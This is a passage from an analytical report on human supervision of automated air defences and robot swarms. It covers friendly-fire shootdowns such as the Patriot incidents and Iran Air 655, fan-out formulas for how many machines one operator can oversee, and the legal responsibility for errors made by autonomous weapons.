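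The official account differs slightly from Hawley's. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found that two Patriot batteries had mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures. Hawley says the crews were responding to a track that didn't come from the jet, and probably never knew they had shot at an aircraft. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

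The Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly-fire loss unlikely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### Hawley's claim about undertrained crews

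Hawley traces both accidents to decisions made long before the war. Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to intercept missiles at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary air traffic. Units were told not to use automatic mode when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, but they used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991 because those interceptions were too fast and complex for a person to direct. The apparent success made the Army so confident that it reduced its crews' training and experience level. By 2002, according to CSET, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

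Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A skilled operator might notice that a supposed missile is flying too slowly, or along a route that friendly jets use, and ask for more information. An unskilled operator knows only how the system has classified the object, and so agrees. If the operator always agrees, the battery fires at the same objects as it would without a crew, whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only veto it. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, which fits the British finding that the crew launched at the Tornado.

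The formula from the previous section shows how much this matters. Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so *p* was about 0.18. If operators stop half of wrong shots and 2 percent of right ones, a veto improves the outcome when a wrong shot is at least 0.18 times as bad as a missed threat. If they can't tell wrong shots from right ones and stop 2 percent of each, a wrong shot must be at least 4.5 times as bad. These thresholds are rough because, with 11 engagements, the true share of wrong ones could plausibly be from 2 to 52 percent.

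The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, similarly recommended giving operators more control. Its task force noted that a largely automatic system with trusting operators suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq only nine enemy missiles arrived amid 41,000 coalition flights. With about 60 Patriot units operating, the radars had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

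One weakness of Hawley's claim is that it is hard to disprove. Anyone can call a crew undertrained after it has missed an error, and Hawley admits that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. The claim is most useful before an accident, as a reason to test whether a crew ever disagrees with the machine when the machine is wrong.

### Iran Air 655

Giving people more control also gives them more chances to make mistakes. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The altitude reading from the ship's Aegis combat system was correct.

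*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs the event from the Pentagon's investigation and later studies. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire at 10:51. Those four minutes were about 15 times the window calculated earlier for a supersonic missile.

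The crew told Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship, but the Aegis display showed the aircraft climbing. A change of track number seems to have caused much of the confusion. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131, which another American ship, USS Sides, was using for it. Aegis reassigned 4474 to a Navy A-6 that was landing on an aircraft carrier. Rogers didn't know about the change, so if he or anyone else asked what 4474 was doing, the correct answer was "descending". The officer responsible for air defence could have checked the airliner's altitude on the display but did not.

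The crew also sent radio warnings and treated the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. But an airline pilot who wasn't listening to those channels wouldn't have replied either, so the silence was almost worthless as evidence.

The Sides received much the same information over a data link. Its captain didn't fire, because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft", and its specialists recognised the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes launched. So the data were good enough for one crew to judge the aircraft correctly. But the Vincennes was in a gun battle, and its officers knew that hesitating could be deadly. A year earlier, the captain of USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without engaging it, and its missiles killed 37 of his sailors. The Navy had then given captains more freedom to fire first.

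CSET overstates when it writes that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Pentagon's investigators, the system could not determine an aircraft's type, so people had to do it. A fully automatic Aegis would not have confused a climb with a descent, but it might still have fired, depending on its rules. The accident is strong evidence that human approval, even with minutes to decide, is not enough to protect an airliner. It is also evidence of a bad display. The Navy spent seven years studying how people make decisions under such stress and redesigned parts of the Aegis interface.

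### Flight 752 and the cost of isolation

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that the air-defence network had repeatedly warned crews of incoming cruise missiles and that the operator mistook the airliner for one. The operator had about ten seconds to decide, and fired without permission after jamming or heavy network traffic blocked an attempt to request it.

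Bode and Watts infer that the battery was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. That is plausible, but it relies on the general's account, and a state that wants to blame one soldier has reason to emphasise human error. If the account is true, the accident shows that requiring a superior's approval is a weak safeguard when the operator can fire without it. A battery that could not fire until permission arrived would not have shot down the airliner, but it might let a real cruise missile through.

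The Tor crew had no clear picture of the civilian air traffic over Tehran, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait had no direct link to its headquarters. The launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, seems to have operated without the command vehicle and search radar that normally support it. In all three cases, a connection to someone with better information might have helped the crew more than extra time at the console.

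### How the Army and the Navy ran similar machines

CSET compares Patriot with Aegis because they do much the same job and can both fire without a human command, but the Army and the Navy have used them very differently. The table draws on CSET's comparison and Hawley's description of the Patriot crew.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying tracks | By hand or automatically | By hand, or automatically under separate rules that a crew can switch on one at a time |
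| Firing after approval | Semi-automatic mode | Several settings, including one that alerts the crew to threats |
| Firing unless vetoed | Automatic mode | Auto-Special |
| Usual preference | Automatic, under the 2002 guidance | Decisions by people |
| People at work | Two operators in a van | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Training | Fixed drills and trust in the system | Continual practice and warnings that equipment fails |

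The Army's approach made crews likely to repeat the machine's mistakes. An Army board criticised the service's training for "rote drills", which taught soldiers to complete a procedure rather than question what they saw. The Navy's approach gave people more chances to notice a mistake, but also to make one, as they did on the Vincennes.

CSET quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews that IFF might malfunction and told them to send aircraft to look at a contact that didn't reply. But if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Navy was still teaching this three years after Iran Air 655. Under that rule, crews without time to check would treat a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as an enemy.

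Comparing the two organisations shows that the same technical options can lead to very different supervision, so a regulator who checks only whether a weapon has a veto button will miss much of how people supervise it. The comparison can't show which approach makes fewer errors, because it covers only one disaster in 1988 and two in 2003, and a cruiser at sea and a battery in the desert face different traffic.

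The Army has since moved towards the Navy's arrangement, after officers accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software together with a Fire Coordination Center, a larger command post similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Hawley reports that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, where training had fallen well short of its goals.

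### The Gettysburg in the Red Sea

The Navy's preference for human decisions did not prevent the accident of December 22, 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two returning American F/A-18s and hit one. ABC News' *Two US Navy pilots shot down over Red Sea* reports that both aviators survived, one with minor injuries.

Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew mistook both jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the Gettysburg's strike group had shot down two such missiles and two attack drones that night, and had reports of more drones in the air. A crew in that position has good reason to expect another missile, but it also knows, or should know, that its own jets are returning.

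The equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Marine Corps Times reports regular outages in Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, and repeated failures in other key systems. The Gettysburg had been in the area for only four days. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training with the strike group, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people who might have challenged the decision didn't do so firmly enough. Officials called the accident preventable, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

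These findings point to human error, but they don't establish how much of the false identification came from software. A crew can make the same announcement and fire the same missile whether the computer gave them a wrong label or they misread a correct one. The remedy depends on which happened, because better training in reading the display won't help much if the display is wrong.

Business Insider adds that the Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire. That near miss may be as informative as the two launches. It is an example of supervision working if a sailor spoke up, or of luck if the aircraft flew out of danger.

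### Has human control become a formality?

Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air-defence systems, think these accidents are signs of a general decline. They argue that decades of upgrades have left operators watching weapons they used to control. Each upgrade was small and sensible, usually a response to faster threats. Together, they made the operator's job both minimal and impossibly complex, because the operator does almost nothing for hours and then has seconds to make a better decision than the software would.

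At least 89 militaries use air defences with automated features, and few governments regard these as a problem. Bode and Watts also argue that this everyday practice sets an unspoken standard of acceptable human control before diplomats have agreed on a written one. If a person who can only press "stop" within a few seconds already counts as in control, a treaty that requires human control may change very little.

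Bode and Watts say control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and can question the machine's conclusion and abort an attack. The Patriot lieutenant in Kuwait met few of these conditions. The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes and a correct altitude on the screen, but lost track of which aircraft was which.

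Bode and Watts's evidence on speed is weaker than it looks. They point out that several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, can go from detecting a target to engaging it in about six seconds, and ask how anyone could deliberate in that time. But that figure measures how quickly the machine can act. A person can have more than a minute to decide when the target is a slow drone. The operator is limited to about six seconds only if the crew has switched on automatic mode or the threat is already close.

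Armed forces have probably not simply accepted the decline, either. After the 2003 accidents, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' freedom to fire, and the Army added a control that requires consent. Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical and that no state has asked whether it should keep automating at all. They are right that most of the changes came only after people had died. But the services did restore approval after the accidents, so they did not treat human control as meaningless.

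### Whether training can restore control

Hawley, on whom Bode and Watts rely heavily, supports parts of both positions. He writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is "an unreasonable performance expectation", and that the Army often meets the requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body" at the console. But he considers highly automated air defences necessary against a mass missile attack, and he spent years trying to improve their crews.

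Hawley wants crews to accept that the system can be wrong, and to learn when to trust it by working through hard cases. He points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as models. People there do dangerous work with few accidents because they expect trouble and look for small signs of it. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school tested this kind of training with soldiers from a working Patriot unit, using expert instructors and repeated practice on specific skills. Armed Forces Journal reports that the results were positive but gives no figures. The Army then let units buy more training equipment but largely kept its old way of teaching.

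The Army's personnel system also made it hard for operators to gain enough experience. Hawley estimated that operators need several years of full-time work to become merely competent, but the Army usually moves them to another post before then. In a later test of Patriot software, the Pentagon's director of testing found that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

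Bode and Watts therefore have a point when they call training necessary but "not a panacea". But the Patriot record can't show that good training fails, because the Army never fully adopted the training that Hawley proposed. The case for that training rests on one promising trial and on analogies with other professions. Laboratory findings on complacency suggest that it would help but wouldn't make crews reliable. It would also need constant upkeep. The cruiser Gettysburg, which had trained too little with its carrier strike group, fired on the carrier's jets even though the group included one of Hawley's model workplaces, the flight deck.

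Better information may help operators as much as better training. Bode and Watts describe an infrared camera on the French Crotale system that lets the operator see the object itself, not just a symbol. According to the manufacturer, an operator can use it to tell a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one, or a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. In clear weather and at short range, such a camera gives the operator evidence that doesn't depend on the radar's label. Neither the Patriot lieutenant nor Captain Rogers had evidence of this kind.

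### The errors nobody counted

Investigators study the mistaken engagements that operators failed to stop. They seldom learn about the ones that operators did stop, because those cause no accident to investigate. If software makes *N* wrong decisions to fire and operators stop a share *d* of them, the number of accidents is *N*(1 − *d*). Patriot's two wrong engagements in 2003 could mean that the software made two such errors and the crews stopped neither, or that it made 20 and the crews stopped 18. Supervision would have prevented no accidents in the first case and 90% of them in the second.

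Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 war, but anecdotes aren't enough to determine *N*. The attention an accident gets also depends on who dies in it. The loss of a jet or an airliner leads to an inquiry, while a crew that mistakenly shoots down its own side's cheap drone may record it as a success.

Accident reports also omit the threats that a supervisor wrongly let through and, usually, the successful engagements. Patriot in 2003 is a partial exception. The Defense Science Board reports that crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection, with eight successful interceptions and one probable success. Crews therefore never wrongly held fire against these missiles, but with only nine cases, the true rate of that error could be as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

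Even official counts of success can be badly wrong. After the 1991 war, official statistics credited Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the overall figure below 9 percent. Part of the difference was that officials counted an interception whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the warhead.

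Armed forces could fill much of this gap by recording every engagement an operator stops and later identifying the object. The third aircraft that the Gettysburg targeted would then appear in the same table as the two it fired at, with a note of who or what prevented the launch.

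## How many machines one person can supervise

The crews in those accidents each ran a single ship or battery. Armed forces want one person to supervise many machines, because operators are scarce and expensive to train. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, described the Pentagon's plan to turn the operator of one vehicle into the manager of several, and noted that an earlier attempt with Predator drones had limited success.

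### The fan-out formula

Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one operator can supervise before performance falls. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. *N* is how long a machine works acceptably unattended, and *I* is how long each intervention takes. Their simplest example is a robot that drives in whatever direction the operator chooses until it meets a tree or a rock. Choosing the direction takes *I*, and the operator can then ignore the robot for *N*. Each machine therefore uses a share *I*/(*N* + *I*) of the operator's time, so the largest number one person can handle is:

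fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I*

If *N* is 60 seconds and *I* is 15, each machine needs 15 seconds out of every 75, or a fifth of the operator's time, so the fan-out is five.

An operator with five such machines would never have a free moment. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the operator should have only three machines. *I* also tends to grow as machines are added, because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. If that raises *I* from 15 to 20 seconds, the fan-out falls from five to four. Designers can raise *N* by making a robot slower, but then it does less work, so a high fan-out isn't always a good sign.

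Cummings and Mitchell's main objection is that the formula leaves out waiting. A machine that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed. With *W* as the waiting time per intervention, the formula becomes:

fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the number of machines one person can supervise falls from five to three. The operator then spends only 45 seconds of every 90 on interventions, but requests can overlap. If five machines each need attention a fifth of the time, at random, then when one needs help there is a 59 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that at least one of the other four does too.

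Cummings and Mitchell ran a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. Counting the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the number of drones one person was predicted to handle by up to 67 percent, which would reduce a prediction of 12 drones to four. Most of the waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated version, where operators only handled exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 percent. A veto can shorten the queue of machines waiting for attention, but it doesn't help an operator notice which machine is about to make a mistake.

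The corrected formula can still overestimate how many machines one person can handle, because queues get longer as machines are added. A waiting time measured with four drones is too short for eight. Cummings and Mitchell therefore present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

### Watching, controlling and correcting

The number of machines one person can supervise also depends on what the operator has to do. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. In the first study, five operators checked 13 readings on each drone for faults. Checking one drone with a paper checklist took about five minutes, so a fault could go unseen for nearly 25 minutes while the operator worked through a group of five. With moderate automation, an experienced operator could supervise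 up to 15 drones efficiently, but the limit was three when operators also had to manage the missions and the cameras.

Porat and colleagues then compared one operator with a team controlling the same number of drones. Teams generally did better, except when the drones had similar tasks or overlapping areas. In those cases, a single operator saved the time a team spent coordinating.

Neither limit shows whether operators catch a machine's mistakes. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues tested this in *Teammates Instead of Tools* with 41 people, who each supervised four simulated drones looking for soldiers in a desert town. Under approval, the software labeled each soldier as friendly, enemy or neutral, and the participant had to confirm it. Under veto, the software filed the label itself, and the participant could change it afterwards. In two less automated versions, participants chose the labels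 themselves, with or without a suggestion.

People identified more targets correctly, with less stress and workload, under approval and veto than in the less automated versions. Approval and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. However, the software mislabeled two targets in each mission, and participants left these errors uncorrected most often under veto. They also found fewer of the soldiers that the drones had missed.

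This is some of the most direct evidence that requiring approval makes people catch more errors, but it is limited. Each mission had only two mislabeled targets, and Rebensky and colleagues describe the pattern without a significance test. The experiment also made vetoing easier than it would be in combat, because participants could correct a label at any time before the five-minute mission ended, while a combat veto has to come before the shot hits.

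### Sixteen search missions

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examined what a supervisor adds to a team of real robots. It analysed 16 missions, 12 of them in a controlled comparison at a Brisbane site belonging to CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The robots had half an hour to search a course with tunnels, stairs, rocks and dead ends for 16 objects, such as ropes, drills and a mannequin representing a survivor. Most missions used two tracked robots and one four-legged Spot, and two added a second Spot.

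In six missions, an operator could redirect the robots or drive them by remote control. In the other six, the robots chose their own routes. The table gives totals or averages.

| Measure | With a supervisor | Robots choosing their own routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
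| Wait before the operator looked at a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Time from looking at it to reporting it | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety incidents | 2 | 3 |

The supervisors helped mainly by sending robots to promising areas and getting them through narrow gaps. They drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. On one course, the unsupervised robots got stuck at an obstacle that a supervised team got past. On an easier course, both teams found all 16 objects, and the unsupervised team finished four minutes sooner.

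Supervision also had drawbacks. Operators rated the supervised missions as significantly more demanding, and they were slower to deal with what the robots found. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who distrusted the software took control and caused robots to roll over, damaging them. After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they would intervene less in future.

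A person still checked every detection in the "full autonomy" missions, and safety staff followed each robot, so the comparison measures the value of steering the robots, not of having people involved at all. The supervised mission also came first in each session, so the operator had already seen the course and its objects before the unsupervised one, which could partly explain the faster checking. There were only two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, and a difference of one safety incident means very little.

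### The Subterranean Challenge

Robinson and colleagues based their course on the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Each team had one person supervising its robots as they explored tunnels, caves and underground buildings. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, teams had an hour to find 40 objects and could submit at most 45 reports. A report scored only if it named the right kind of object and placed it within five metres of its actual position.

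That rule made the supervisor's judgement valuable. The robots' detectors had to be sensitive enough to work in unfamiliar places, so they raised many false alarms, and the supervisor had to sort the real objects from the rest. CSIRO's team found that several robots could overwhelm one person with pictures, so it added software that tracked each object and removed repeated detections before sending the rest. The team tied for the highest score and came second on the tie-break. Its solution suggests that engineers can raise fan-out by reducing false alarms, even if the robots need just as much help with driving.

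The other four of the 16 missions were hour-long practice runs in natural caves in Queensland, which the team organised after the pandemic stopped an official round. The supervised robots found 16 of 44 objects, or 36 percent, compared with 94 percent in Brisbane. This difference is much larger than the nine percentage points a supervisor added in Brisbane. A fan-out measured on one site may therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same team and similar robots.

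One of the Brisbane operators thought four robots would be the limit for a half-hour search of that course. With more, an operator can't manage each robot closely, and can't attend to the others while manually controlling one.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

A DARPA programme called OFFSET went far beyond four. In its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person at a time directed a swarm of small drones and ground robots through a mock town. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. On the main days of data collection, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

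The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases that the commander could start one by one. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let software choose the vehicles. Oregon State University quotes Julie Adams comparing this to a quarterback selecting a play. The vehicles planned their own routes, and drones flew home when their batteries ran low. The commander therefore supervised a much smaller number of groups and tasks instead of making separate decisions for a hundred vehicles.

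Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. An algorithm turned these into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 3.2 percent were in the overload range. With one score every five seconds, that is about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that overload was frequent but lasted just a few minutes at a time.

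The 3.2 percent may be too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an existing model's average for the visual part of the workload. Searching a crowded virtual town is mostly visual work, and an average doesn't show the moments when there was too much to see. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. But the commanders' own ratings support the general finding. On the first seven shifts with ratings, their average workload was between 22 and 37 out of 100.

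Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years, so a newly trained soldier might struggle more. They shared command of the largest real swarm, which had 140 vehicles. Many other people kept it running, including safety spotters and staff who changed batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account from OFFSET, describes five human roles. In that team, the commander set the objectives and a separate operator gave the swarm its orders. "One person" in these trials means one person giving orders. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't mean that an army could replace a hundred operators with one.

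The most important limitation of OFFSET for protection missions is that the swarm hardly had to identify anything. DARPA marked enemies, civilians and bombs with printed codes that the vehicles' cameras could easily read and look up in a table, so the commander never had to decide whether someone was an enemy or a civilian. OFFSET shows that one person can direct the movements of a very large swarm, but it does not show that one person can check the swarm's choice of targets.

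Some swarms are even harder to supervise. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) distinguish swarms that take orders from a central command node from those whose members coordinate among themselves. They argue that approval is virtually impossible in the second kind, and a live veto impractical, because no single point makes the decisions and people can't follow the group's behaviour in real time. People can still set limits in advance and review the swarm's actions afterward. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich therefore prefer central control with backup nodes. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, and central control depends on radio links that an enemy will try to jam. Still, the argument suggests that a commander who chooses a leaderless swarm will have to rely largely on limits set in advance.

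### From search robots to weapons

The fan-out formula gives 13 as the number of Ukrainian self-flying interceptors one operator could handle, if selecting a target takes 5 seconds and the interceptor's flight to it takes 60. This assumes the operator can start them one after another.

In an attack, requests for attention arrive together. If all five machines from the first example needed a 15-second decision at the same time, the last one would wait a minute. A search robot would lose only a minute of searching, but with a weapon, the time to decide might already have run out.

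A sudden increase may also make people less accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour. When the swarm grew by two or four drones from one clip to the next, accuracy changed little. When it grew by eight, accuracy was lower than when the previous clip had already shown a swarm of the larger size. The participants were online volunteers doing an artificial task, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to trained crews. But an air-defence operator may well face a much bigger jump, from an empty screen to 20 tracks within seconds.

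Delays that hardly matter in a search can be fatal in air defence. The supervisors in Brisbane took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and still found 94 percent of the objects, because objects such as ropes did not move. The subsonic missile in the earlier example leaves a ship's crew only 73 seconds to decide. The Brisbane results therefore do not show that one person could supervise four air-defence batteries.

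*N* is also much harder to measure for a weapon. A search robot that gets stuck stops making progress, so researchers can time how long it works unattended. A battery that has mislabeled a friendly aircraft appears to be working normally until it fires. If it meets no friendly aircraft for a month, nothing has tested the supervisor, so testers can't conclude that *N* is a month and that one person can supervise thousands of batteries. Identical machines may also share a fault, so a bad software update could make them all need a veto at once.

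For weapons, limiting how many urgent decisions one person may face at once would be more useful than limiting how many machines they may supervise. Suppose one operator watches ten sites, and each has an alarm 1 percent of the time. If the alarms are independent, two or more sites will have one at once only about 0.4 percent of the time, so one person would nearly always be enough. But an enemy can attack several sites together, and has a good reason to do so if it knows they share an operator. The army would then need other operators ready to take over some of the sites within seconds. Porat and colleagues found that teams usually outperform individuals, but warn that people can become disoriented when they switch to someone else's task. A reserve operator who has been following the same situation would be much more useful than one who has to be called to the console.

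## Legal responsibility and the rules now in force

When an operator misses a machine's mistake, responsibility may fall on the operator, the commander who deployed the machine, the company that made it, or the state that owns it. Responsibility also takes several forms. A court may convict someone of a crime, an army may end an officer's career, and a government may pay the victims' families without admitting fault.

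### Who answered for past accidents

Nobody faced a court martial for shooting down Iran Air 655. Relatives of some of the victims sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims against both because US law bars lawsuits over combat activities in wartime. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

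In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for helping to bring the launcher that shot down Flight MH17 to eastern Ukraine and deploy it, although nobody had identified the crew that fired. The men may well have wanted to hit a military aircraft, but the court held that they had no legal right to take part in the fighting, so the mistake didn't excuse them. An Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces over the loss of Flight 752 and gave the longest sentence to the commander of the battery. An association of victims' families rejected the trial, saying it was meant to protect more senior officials.

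Lawful combatants are usually hard to convict for honest mistakes. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an operator who thinks an airliner is a cruise missile doesn't intend to attack civilians. Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they knew or should have known their subordinates were about to commit. But this rule requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a machine can't commit one. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander's own decision to use the machine was criminal.

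Tan gives an example of how unclear legal responsibility can become. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the drones search for them one by one. If a drone then attacks something unlawfully, it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

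The law on states is simpler because a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for all acts of its armed forces. Victims don't have to identify a guilty individual, but they still need a court that will hear their claim. Foreign courts generally refuse to judge another state's military operations, and *Koohi* shows that the state's own courts may refuse too.

American weapons makers have strong protection from liability for design faults. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a contractor isn't liable if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. This is fair when the government understood the design and chose it anyway, but less so for software that learns from examples, because neither the government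 nor the contractor may know about a danger until the weapon encounters an unfamiliar aircraft.

### The claimed responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does, which nobody can fully do for a machine that keeps learning. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could behave unpredictably, the commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have foreseen it, and nobody can meaningfully punish an aircraft. Sparrow concluded that nobody could justly be blamed, and that using such a weapon is wrong because someone must be able to answer for each death in war.

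The step about the commander is the weakest. A commander who can't predict a particular attack can still know that the weapon makes mistakes, and can decide whether to accept that risk. Horowitz's defence of missiles that find their own targets relies on the same point. It would be unfair to treat the commander as though they had ordered the killing of prisoners, but fair to blame them for sending a poorly understood weapon to a place where soldiers were likely to surrender.

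Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) compares autonomous weapons with other engineered products, for which regulators set a tolerable failure rate. If a regulator accepts one wrong shot for every 10,000 friendly aircraft that pass, and 20,000 pass during a war, two wrong shots would be expected. If two occur, the crew and the maker may have done nothing wrong, but the officials who accepted that rate have to justify it. The probability of six or more at that rate is under 2 percent, so if six occur, investigators have good reason to suspect the weapon, the tests or the way the army used it.

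That reply won't satisfy someone who thinks every wrongful death needs a culprit, though many ordinary accidents don't have one either. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody intended them. She called these violations "war torts". Compensation would help victims who can't prove anyone's guilt and would give governments a financial reason to test their weapons properly. But governments would have to agree to it, and they have been careful to protect themselves from such claims.

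### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. She compared this to the way the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that here the operator protects the system.

One of Elish's examples is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. US safety investigators found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on a safety driver to step in. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided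 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame, since a driver watching the road would probably have had time to brake or swerve. But the investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had asked one person to sit for hours in a car that usually drove well and to react within seconds when it didn't. Experiments going back to 1993 suggested that people do this badly.

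An army could avoid blaming its operators unfairly by measuring beforehand what they can reasonably catch. If trained crews stop 30 percent of wrong shots in realistic tests, missing one isn't good evidence of negligence, because most crews would have missed it too. The officers who saw the test results and deployed the weapon anyway should answer for the shot instead. An operator who ignored a clear warning or left the console could still be at fault.

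### What the Pentagon's directive requires

American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement when planning a mission, hours before the weapon fires. As Tan notes, the standard doesn't require operators to be in constant control.

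The word "appropriate" is vague on purpose. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. A single rule for a minefield, a warship and a border fence would indeed be a bad one. But the directive gives officers no method for working out the right level for a particular weapon, so it is hard to prove that anyone has broken it.

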